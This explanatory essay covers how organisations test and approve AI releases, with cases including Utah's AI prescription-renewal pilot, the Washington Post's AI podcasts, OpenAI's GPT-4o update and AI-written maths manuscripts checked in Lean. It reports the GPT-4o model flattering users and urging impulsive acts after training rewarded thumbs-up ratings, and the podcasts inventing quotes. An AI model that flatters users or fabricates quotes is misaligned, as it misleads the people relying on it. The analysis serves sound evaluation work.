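The hospital can get more from the same number of reviews by reading more of the dangerous messages. If 50 of the 1,000 messages concern risky drugs or alarming symptoms, a random sample of 100 would include about five of them. Experts could instead read all 50, plus 50 of the 950 routine messages. If serious errors occur only in the dangerous messages, experts will then read every message that contains one.

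The team then has to weight the results when it calculates an overall failure rate. Suppose experts mark 3 of the 50 dangerous messages (6%) and 1 of the 50 routine ones (2%) as failures. Dangerous messages make up only 5% of the total, so the estimated overall rate is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.2%, rather than the 4% an unweighted count would give. The team also has to keep reading a random sample of routine messages, because a dangerous message can look routine.

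### Is it enough to match clinicians?

An obvious source for the limits in these examples is the error rate of the clinicians who answer the messages now. People make serious mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the US. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners looking for rare targets. A hospital that insisted on near-perfection from AI could leave its patients with worse care than the AI would have provided.

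But comparing two low error rates takes many cases. If clinicians fail 1% of the time, Kaur's calculations imply that a team would need about 3,700 cases from the clinicians and another 3,700 from the AI to have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI fails half as often.

Measuring agreement with a clinician can't replace this comparison. If the clinician is wrong in 3% of cases, a perfect AI agrees with the clinician only 97% of the time and will usually fail a rule requiring more than 98% agreement. It would be more likely to pass if it made the same mistakes. When the two disagree, someone who doesn't know which answer came from the AI should therefore decide which was right.

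Matching clinicians who work alone may also be the wrong target, because a hospital using pre-release review already has clinicians and AI working together. Suppose the AI's drafts and clinicians' own replies both fail 2% of the time, and reviewing clinicians catch 60% of the bad drafts and add no faults of their own. Patients then receive a bad reply 0.8% of the time. If the hospital stops the review because the AI has "matched" its clinicians, that rate rises to 2%. Faster replies might justify the increase, but the hospital should know about it when it decides.

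Levy and Perl argue that a competent authority should set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system, because the choice is a value judgement that testing cannot settle. In a hospital, that authority is whoever the release policy names. The clinicians' error rate is a reasonable upper limit for most faults, but where clinicians cause serious harm too often, the hospital should set a lower limit.

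## What happened when Utah staged the approval of AI prescription renewals?

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company. Under the plan, physicians would first check every renewal before it went out, then check renewals afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. It got one from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in May 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. It negotiates the terms with the company and calls the result a regulatory mitigation agreement.

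The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would not enforce certain rules against the company. Patients kept their right to sue, and either the Office or Doctronic could end the agreement at any time for any reason.

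### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, then searches the prescription network Surescripts for a more recent prescription. The patient answers questions about the drug's purpose, effectiveness and side effects, and about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI approved the renewal and refer it back.

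Renewal is a fairly cautious choice for a first capability, because a clinician has already picked the drug and the dose. The system can't change either, and it can't renew controlled substances. But the original list of 192 medicines included some that can do serious harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

### Three phases and no pass mark

In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before anything goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter, and examine the whole system once a year.

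The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but doesn't require any particular result. As written, a system that physicians disagreed with half the time would move to phase two after its 250th patient, unless the Office used its power to impose further safeguards or end the pilot. Utah therefore relied on officials' discretion, although a team would normally want an exit criterion.

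Some of the measures would also make poor targets. A rising approval rate could mean that the AI is handling more cases correctly or has become careless. Phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed, and a system that approved everything would probably do well on both. A more useful requirement is that the company's monthly reports give physicians' agreement with the AI separately for the requests it accepted and denied.

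A later agreement with another company, Legion, includes pass marks. The comparison below is based on the Doctronic contract and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the Legion terms.

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 192 drugs for conditions from asthma to heart disease | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants |
| Review before the order reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients, with no pass mark | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
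| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients, with no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Sampling review | 5% to 10% of renewals a month | A random sample each month |

Legion's 250 cases also provide stronger evidence because they cover a much narrower task. Its AI must hand a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, and it can't renew antipsychotics. Doctronic's first 250 patients could average little more than one per drug.

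### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

Press reports describe a stricter rule for Doctronic than the signed agreement does. Fortune (2026) wrote that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Medical Economics (2026) attributed a similar rule to the company. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure and describes the pilot's safeguards as meaningful.

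The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so the stricter rule would require 2,250 reviews before every class could leave phase one. The contract's version would barely test some classes. Only 5 of the 192 drugs are in the class for preventing blood clots, so if patients were spread evenly across the list, about six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one.

The most likely explanation is that Doctronic chose or later accepted a stricter rule than the one it had signed. The Office's director can amend the protocol in writing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. This slow progress fits the explanation, but the Office could also have kept the pilot in phase one for other reasons.

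### What the 99% before launch measured

At the launch, a spokesperson for Utah's commerce department said the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The claim is probably based on the 99.2% figure in Doctronic's proposal to the state. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits by phone or video, which two of the company's founders helped write.

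The study compared the AI's treatment plans with clinicians' plans for patients with urgent complaints. It didn't test renewals, where the main danger is that something has changed since the last prescription.

Its measure of agreement was also loose. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 of 500 visits (81%) and differed in 95, but their treatment plans failed to align in only 4. In at least 91 visits, then, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the most likely diagnosis but had plans that counted as aligned. This can be reasonable, because different minor illnesses often call for the same treatment. But aligned plans are little evidence of whether an AI can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug.

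### How 91% became 97%

In five months of live data, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review a case agreed with the AI 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company has publicised a higher figure, 97%, which counts a case as agreement if either of two physicians agreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's online essay *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the 97% figure is the company's own.

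Out of every 100 decisions, the first physician agreed with the AI on 91, and the second physician reviewed only the 9 where the first had disagreed. To bring agreement to 97, the second physician must have sided with the AI in about 6 of those 9.

A second physician reviewed only the decisions that the first had rejected, so this procedure could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician who tossed a coin would have raised it from 91% to 95.5% on average. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91 decisions that the first had accepted, and had rejected 5 of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI on 86 decisions and at least one would have agreed on 97. The agreement rate would then have been 11 points lower if it required both physicians to agree with the AI rather than just one.

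The 97% figure has a legitimate use because physicians disagree about some renewals, and a decision that one of two physicians supports may well be within normal practice. But readers also need to know how an ordinary physician's decisions would score under the same procedure. Those decisions would probably score well too.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, offers a more informative comparison. It reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, but it gives no numbers. Second reviews of disagreements alone can't provide those numbers, because they omit all the cases where the first physician and the AI agreed.

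If two physicians agree on renewals only about 91% of the time, as claimed, an AI as good as either of them would almost certainly fail Legion's 98% test. Agreement may be higher for Legion's narrower list of drugs, but the state would need to measure it to know whether 98% is a sensible pass mark.

Chance alone doesn't explain the 91% agreement. If physicians approved roughly the same share of requests as the AI did, the two would agree by chance about 60% of the time, and 91% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.78. That is much higher than the kappa of 0.29 between the two clinicians in the hospital example.

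It may still be too high. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the agreement doesn't require them to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Automation bias could therefore have led them to accept some decisions they would not have made themselves.

### The cases the AI sent to physicians

An agreement rate also combines dangerous renewals with needless referrals, which cost only time.

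Out of 100 cases, the AI recommends 72 for renewal and refers 28. If the 91% covers both kinds of decision, physicians disagree with 9 of the 100. They may have approved every renewal the AI recommended, if all 9 were referrals, or judged as many as one in eight of those renewals wrong, if all 9 were renewals.

The state believes most of the mistakes were on the cautious side. Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, told the Associated Press that the system often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The slides for the medical board likewise describe the AI as generally too cautious and the disagreements as mostly mild.

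According to an earlier update on the page for the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months of the pilot. The company rated its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

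These results are encouraging, but a physician was still checking every request, so a dangerous renewal would normally appear in the data as a disagreement rather than an injury. The Office also had no strong evidence yet that patients were better off, though it had heard from people who liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages.

### The dispute with the medical board

The state body that oversees doctors' licences was not involved. In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that they asked the state to "immediately suspend" the pilot. They also wanted people with medical training to review such pilots before they start.

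They argued on medical grounds that a renewal is also a chance to notice changes in the patient. The board's head told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. For example, someone who has been taking a blood thinner safely may have developed a stomach ulcer, which makes the drug dangerous. The American Medical Association similarly said that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes".

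State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said that physicians were still reviewing every request and promised to involve the board more in future, but they did not suspend the pilot. The advocacy group Public Citizen sided with the board and asked Utah to stop the pilot until someone had reviewed the system's legality and safety.

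The board has the stronger case on the process. In its proposal, Doctronic promised to share its performance results with the state medical board and presented the pilot as something the board could learn from. It is hard to see why the state would accept those terms without telling the board. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) adds that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor.

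The state's reply on safety is convincing for phase one. While a physician authorises each renewal, a suspension would prevent little harm and would stop the collection of evidence. But the reply doesn't cover the later phases, which worried the board most, and the agreement had no pass mark that might have reassured the board.

According to its slides, the state later arranged for a third party to validate Doctronic's data, clarified who is liable, and set up an advisory group that includes clinicians. It also asked the board to help judge about 40 new proposals. The slides mention that one drug had come off the list. By July, officials had removed several, including one for irregular heartbeats.

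### Data the system can't see

A patient's own clinic usually has test results, diagnoses and notes from past visits, while Doctronic's system has the photograph, the prescription history and whatever the patient tells it. It asks whether the patient has had the recommended blood tests, but a patient may answer yes without knowing that the results were bad. An article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 also criticised the pilot over data the system can't access.

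The state had considered this problem in May. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. It compared the AI with how renewals already happen across the US, where clinicians often decide without a full record. A doctor in an urgent-care clinic, for example, may never have met the patient.

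This is a fair answer to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal physician. It is less persuasive for a patient whose regular doctor has the full record, because the new service would decide with less information than that doctor has. The state seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since its slides list improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

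Missing data also limits what the agreement rates can show. If a reviewing physician sees only what the AI collected, both would miss a failing kidney that the patient didn't mention. They would approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Finding such errors would require comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full records.

### 2,317 requests

In January, just after the state announced the pilot, a Doctronic founder told Fortune that tens of thousands of people in Utah might use the system in its first year. On October 22, the radio station KUER published usage figures from company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of those figures, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

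That is about a quarter, well below the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended renewal. The two figures probably measure different things. A request can fail before the AI makes any medical decision, for instance if the patient gives up, the photograph is unreadable or the drug isn't on the list. An agreement rate leaves out these requests, so it can be high even when most people who try the service don't get a renewal from it.

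Low volume also weakens the plan for phase three. The service completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or fewer than 67 a month. A monthly review of 5% to 10% would cover about three to seven of them, so a serious fault could easily go unnoticed for years. A minimum number of reviews would be safer than a percentage until many more people use the service.

### New pilots and a draft law

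Utah expanded the programme before Doctronic had finished its first phases. On October 5, 2026, the state announced new pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The Office also signed agreements with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Three of the pilots could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

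*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot that goes beyond renewals. Nolla Health's AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne, with three stages of physician review. Doctronic's renewal results are of limited help in assessing this pilot, because an AI that renews a prescription can rely on a clinician's earlier diagnosis, while Nolla's must also get the diagnosis right.

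On November 24 the Office proposed permanent rules in a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft in detail. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count. Neither does review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time, even if that clinician signs every one.

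By this definition, only phase one of Doctronic's plan includes meaningful review. The draft would allow systems without meaningful review to operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and that agreement could not waive malpractice liability. A company or hospital that controls such a system could face a malpractice suit as if it were a health care provider.

Liability may also affect how physicians review. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A physician who thinks the AI is being too cautious therefore has a legal reason to go along with it. In another study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, but 53% did when the radiologist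 had also read it beforehand. Judging the case before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect reviewers in court as well as make their reviews more independent.

Doctronic's original 12 months ran out in October 2026. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as operating under a state agreement, so the Office has presumably granted an extension. The contract allows only one extension, of up to a year. If the draft becomes law in its present form, the legislature would have to change the rules again to make unsupervised renewals permanent, even if phases two and three produce good results.

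## Who can stop a release, and when is early release justified?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic had no pass marks, so officials had to judge each result as it came. A release policy settles such questions beforehand. The hospital team's hardest decision is when to let drafts reach patients before a clinician has read them, and its policy for that step could look like this:

| Question | The hospital's rule |
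|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief medical officer, on written advice from the senior clinician who leads the review. Developers present results but have no vote. |
| On what evidence? | Clinicians score 470 random live drafts before anyone edits them, and fail at most 5. |
| What blocks release? | Any draft that could delay emergency care or that wrongly tells a patient to stop a vital drug. |
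| Who can grant an exception? | The chief executive, in writing, for up to 30 days, and never for a blocking failure. |
| Who can reverse the decision? | Any clinician on duty can switch the system off. Only the chief medical officer can switch it back on. |
| What goes on file? | The versions tested, every round of results, any objections, and the reasons for the decision. |

The numbers are examples, and the division of powers matters more. Developers have no vote because they want the system to pass. The person who decides on release can't also waive the rules, or the rules would have little force. Stopping the system is much easier than starting it, because if a clinician switches it off by mistake, colleagues only have an afternoon of extra messages to handle. A clinician who spots a dangerous reply on a Saturday should be able to switch the system off without finding an executive first.

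Exceptions are sometimes sensible. If flu doubles the number of messages while half the clinicians are ill, a system that narrowly missed its pass mark may be better than no reply. Giving each exception an end date means someone has to decide again whether it is still justified. If the hospital keeps granting exceptions, the pass mark is probably wrong or nobody takes it seriously.

The file should include failed rounds because a pass on the fourth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. A system that fails 2% of the time has about a 9% chance of passing the test in the table, but about a 31% chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

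### Fixing the threshold before the results

Suppose no one has set the required pass rate before the results arrive, and 91% of drafts have passed. People who have spent a year on the system will find 90% reasonable, and people who distrust it will prefer 95%. They may all be sincere, but they are choosing the required rate to fit the result.

A system's supporters can also choose which measure counts after seeing the results. Suppose a mediocre system has a 20% chance of looking good by luck on each of five independent measures. It then has a 67% chance of looking good on at least one, and its supporters can claim that was the measure they cared about all along.

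A limit fixed in advance can still be wrong. If clinicians' own replies fail 3% of the time, a limit of 1% may be too strict. The team can change the limit for the next round of new drafts, but it shouldn't apply the new limit to the drafts it has just read.

When nobody knows enough to choose a sensible threshold, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) suggests a staged release that gradually exposes more people, with safeguards and monitoring that can detect early signs of harm. Someone must still decide in advance which signs of harm would stop the release.

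### The Washington Post's podcasts

On December 10, 2025, the Washington Post launched Your Personal Podcast, which generates audio briefings on topics the listener chooses. *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that within 48 hours, Post staff had noticed mispronounced words and misattributed or invented quotes. Some scripts also presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position.

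The newspaper tested the scripts before launch, and Tani (2025) published the results in *‘Iterate through’*. Testers marked each script as a pass or a fail, and the newsroom used the categories "publishable" and "not". Testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, "as a precaution", because the company wanted the fullest possible list of problems. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed.

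This helped find faults but was a poor way to estimate how many scripts were unfit to publish, because the failure rate doesn't distinguish doubtful scripts from clear failures, or mispronounced names from invented quotes. But even if half the failures in the best round were only doubtful, about a third of the scripts would still have failed.

More damagingly, the review concluded that further small changes to the AI's instructions were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product team still recommended release, with a label saying the tool was a work in progress, and said it would "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom. That plan makes sense only if the team had larger changes in mind. Tani's reports mention no such changes, nor do they mention a failure rate that would have stopped the launch.

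The Post argued that this is how companies build digital products. A spokesperson said that the podcast was clearly labelled as a beta, or trial version, and that products get a full launch only if they prove "successful for the customer". The paper planned to keep publishing the podcasts, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. A product executive at a rival news organisation told Tani that users often ask for personalised features. Tani doubted that many people wanted this feature but thought the paper was right to try a range of products.

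A beta label is an honest warning, and it may be enough for flaws listeners can hear, such as a clumsy voice or a strange pause. It doesn't help them much with invented quotes, which they can't detect by listening. Success with customers is a poor test of accuracy, since an invented quote may be more entertaining than a real one. The people the podcast misquotes also never agreed to take part in a beta.

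The newsroom knew the most about what the Post should publish, but it apparently couldn't block the launch. The head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and one editor wrote, "If we were serious we would pull this tool immediately."

The Post had options between withdrawing the tool and releasing it as it was. Editors probably couldn't check every personalised script, but a few lines of code can check whether each quotation appears word for word in the original article. Blocking any script with an unmatched quotation would have caught most invented quotes, though not misattributed ones.

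### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more extensive review process and still released a bad update. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out a new, noticeably *sycophantic* version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, along with safety tests that mostly covered malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one.

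The automated tests looked good, and the users liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about flattery. No release test measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it.

The company therefore had to decide whether a vague concern was enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update and later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

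The good scores were weaker evidence than they seemed. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Its A/B tests also counted thumbs-up ratings, so they were unlikely to expose the problem.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. But the testers' concern was hard to act on. Nathan Lambert explains in the newsletter Interconnects AI that models often seem odd during development, and it is difficult to tell what is wrong or even whether anything is.

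A release policy can give weight to such concerns without letting each one block a launch. For example, testers could get two days to find specific examples of what seems "slightly off", and whoever decides on release would have to respond to them in writing. A few dozen conversations in which users proposed bad ideas would probably have exposed the flattery.

OpenAI monitored the update after release. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad behaviour could affect many people.

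Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. These commitments address the missing test and the lack of a rule for blocking release. However, OpenAI doesn't say in its account who will weigh testers' concerns against good scores, or how serious a concern has to be to block a launch.

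### The case for early release

Some failures appear only in use. In Toronto, a model that did well on past kidney images did no better than guessing on new ones because the file format had changed. At Penda Health, the AI tool became slow when many clinicians used it at once. A panel reading old cases would have found neither problem. Panels are also too small to find rare faults. A single reviewer would need more than a year to read enough draft replies to rule out a failure that occurs once in 10,000, but a large service can produce 10,000 replies in a day.

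Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI says that tests can't predict every problem and that real use reveals what matters to people. One of the main things it learned was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Delay can also harm people, and that harm is easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report about a symptom that a clinician missed while a better system was still in testing. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because no organisation can prevent every failure and the attempt can waste scarce resources.

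Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 messages a month that describe a dangerous symptom, and clinicians miss the danger in 10 of them. A new system would miss either 5 or 20, with equal probability. Six more months of testing would show which, but patients would keep receiving the current service in the meantime. The table shows how many dangers the hospital would miss over those six months, compared with waiting.

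| | Good system | Bad system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now and withdraw a bad system after a month | 30 fewer | 10 more | 10 fewer |
| Release now and don't measure | 30 fewer | 60 more | 15 more |

So early release can be safer than waiting, even when the system is as likely to be bad as good. Supporters of early release would add that the hospital can reduce the possible harm further by starting with 1% of patients and keeping the old process ready.

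### The reply, and what decides

The benefit in this example depends on detecting a bad system within a month. A sample of 100 dangerous messages would contain about two misses by the bad system on average, but it would have a 13% chance of containing none. Experts would therefore have to read several hundred dangerous messages and recognise the misses.

Teams can also learn much of this without an unsupervised release. The Toronto team discovered its file-format problem in a silent trial. Penda learned that its tool was slow while clinicians still made every decision. The argument about unforeseen failures is also a weak defense of the Post's release, because its testers had already found that the AI introduced errors and bias.

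Releasing to a few users first limits harm only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI tried its update on a small number of users before the full launch, but their approval gave the company false confidence.

Whether early release is justified depends partly on whether the team can undo its consequences as well as roll back the software. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it couldn't undo an impulsive decision that the new one had encouraged.

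Whether early release is justified also depends on who bears the harm. Volunteers who know that a product is unfinished can accept some risk in exchange for trying it early. Patients who write to their usual clinic haven't made that choice, and neither have people whom a podcast misquotes. An organisation that gains from a launch while others bear the harm is likely to launch too soon.

User feedback is more useful when users can detect errors. Programmers soon notice if an AI's code doesn't run, but patients usually can't tell what is missing from a reply, so experts have to review those replies.

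A team can justify early release by what it will learn only if it is measuring and has decided what result would make it stop. Measurement isn't enough when a failure could cause death or serious injury, because the team may detect the failure only after someone has been hurt. The hospital should keep pre-release review for messages that carry such a risk.

Judged this way, OpenAI was right to monitor its update and withdraw it quickly, but wrong to rely on users to detect a fault that many of them liked. The Post's decision is harder to defend, because it knew about many of the errors and listeners couldn't detect the worst of them, though a bad podcast is less likely to injure anyone than bad medical advice.

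### What general frameworks leave to the team

A hospital or newspaper can take much of its release procedure from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to a summary by the consultancy AvISO, the standard's deployment guidance recommends "release criteria" such as passing tests, meeting performance targets and getting management approval. Under the ISO/IEC (2023) guidance, an organisation's AI policy should include a process for exceptions. Staff should be able to report concerns, anonymously if necessary, to qualified people with the power to investigate, and the organisation should protect them from reprisals.

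ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't supply the targets, and organisations may replace its guidance with their own methods. University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides, notes that the standard's controls for the life of an AI system leave "many details undefined".

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and similarly general. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes for organisations to achieve. For example, executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk, someone should determine whether deployment should proceed, and staff should know who is responsible for deactivating a system that behaves badly.

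NIST also recommends documenting any risks that an organisation can't or won't measure. At OpenAI, a note that nobody had tested for flattery might have made the good scores less persuasive. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation must decide how much risk to accept unless a law or professional rule sets a limit. NIST is revising the framework.

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. *Article 17*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires these providers to have a written quality management system. It must include procedures for testing before, during and after development, the frequency of those tests, a process for managing changes, and the responsibilities of managers and staff, but the article sets no pass marks for the tests.

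These duties don't apply yet. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 17 will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

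Providers can already prepare with EN 18286, a European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. It gained legal status as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must prove that the provider broke the rules the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute, because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's requirements, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out.

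Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards can't contain meaningful pass marks for every field, because an error rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a general standard for methods and records, and separate standards that set the limits for each sector. Until someone writes a standard for patient messages, the hospital has to decide for itself whether 5 failures in 470 drafts are too many.

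## What if experts cannot check the work?

A hospital that tests 470 draft replies before release relies on clinicians who have time to read them and can tell a good draft from a bad one. If 1,000 messages arrive each day, the clinicians could still judge any single reply, but they don't have time to read them all. If an AI proposes a new treatment for a rare disease, the proposal may be only two pages long, but perhaps no doctor at the hospital can say whether the treatment would work. Hiring more doctors with the same training would give the hospital enough time to check the replies, but it would not help the hospital judge the treatment.

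Mathematicians faced both problems in autumn 2026. They can check work by computer in a way that most fields cannot, so other fields will probably have a harder time.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, describing progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

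Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn in a day, but the true error rate could be much higher. At a week per manuscript, one person would take about 15 years to read them all, and nobody is a specialist in all those subjects. The manuscripts also depend on one another, so a single mistake can invalidate several results.

### What a proof checker settles

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a programming language in which people or AIs write mathematics that a computer can check. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

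A Lean proof starts with definitions and a statement built from them. Lean then checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A tired referee can overlook a wrong minus sign, but Lean rejects any step that depends on it. Lean helps with volume because it can check the thousandth proof as carefully as the first, and with difficulty because the person running it doesn't need to understand the argument. It is also much easier to use than it was. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results.

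But Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it, so people trying to prove it would find the mistake.

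A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true and fairly easy to prove, since Fermat proved the case n = 4. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of the whole theorem.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post says its writer hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and it considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for mistakes that would make the statement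 false, such as leaving a group off the list. But the proof would still pass if the list included something extra by mistake.

OpenAI's release shows why readers need to compare the code with the paper. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but readers can easily assume that a result with Lean code has been checked.

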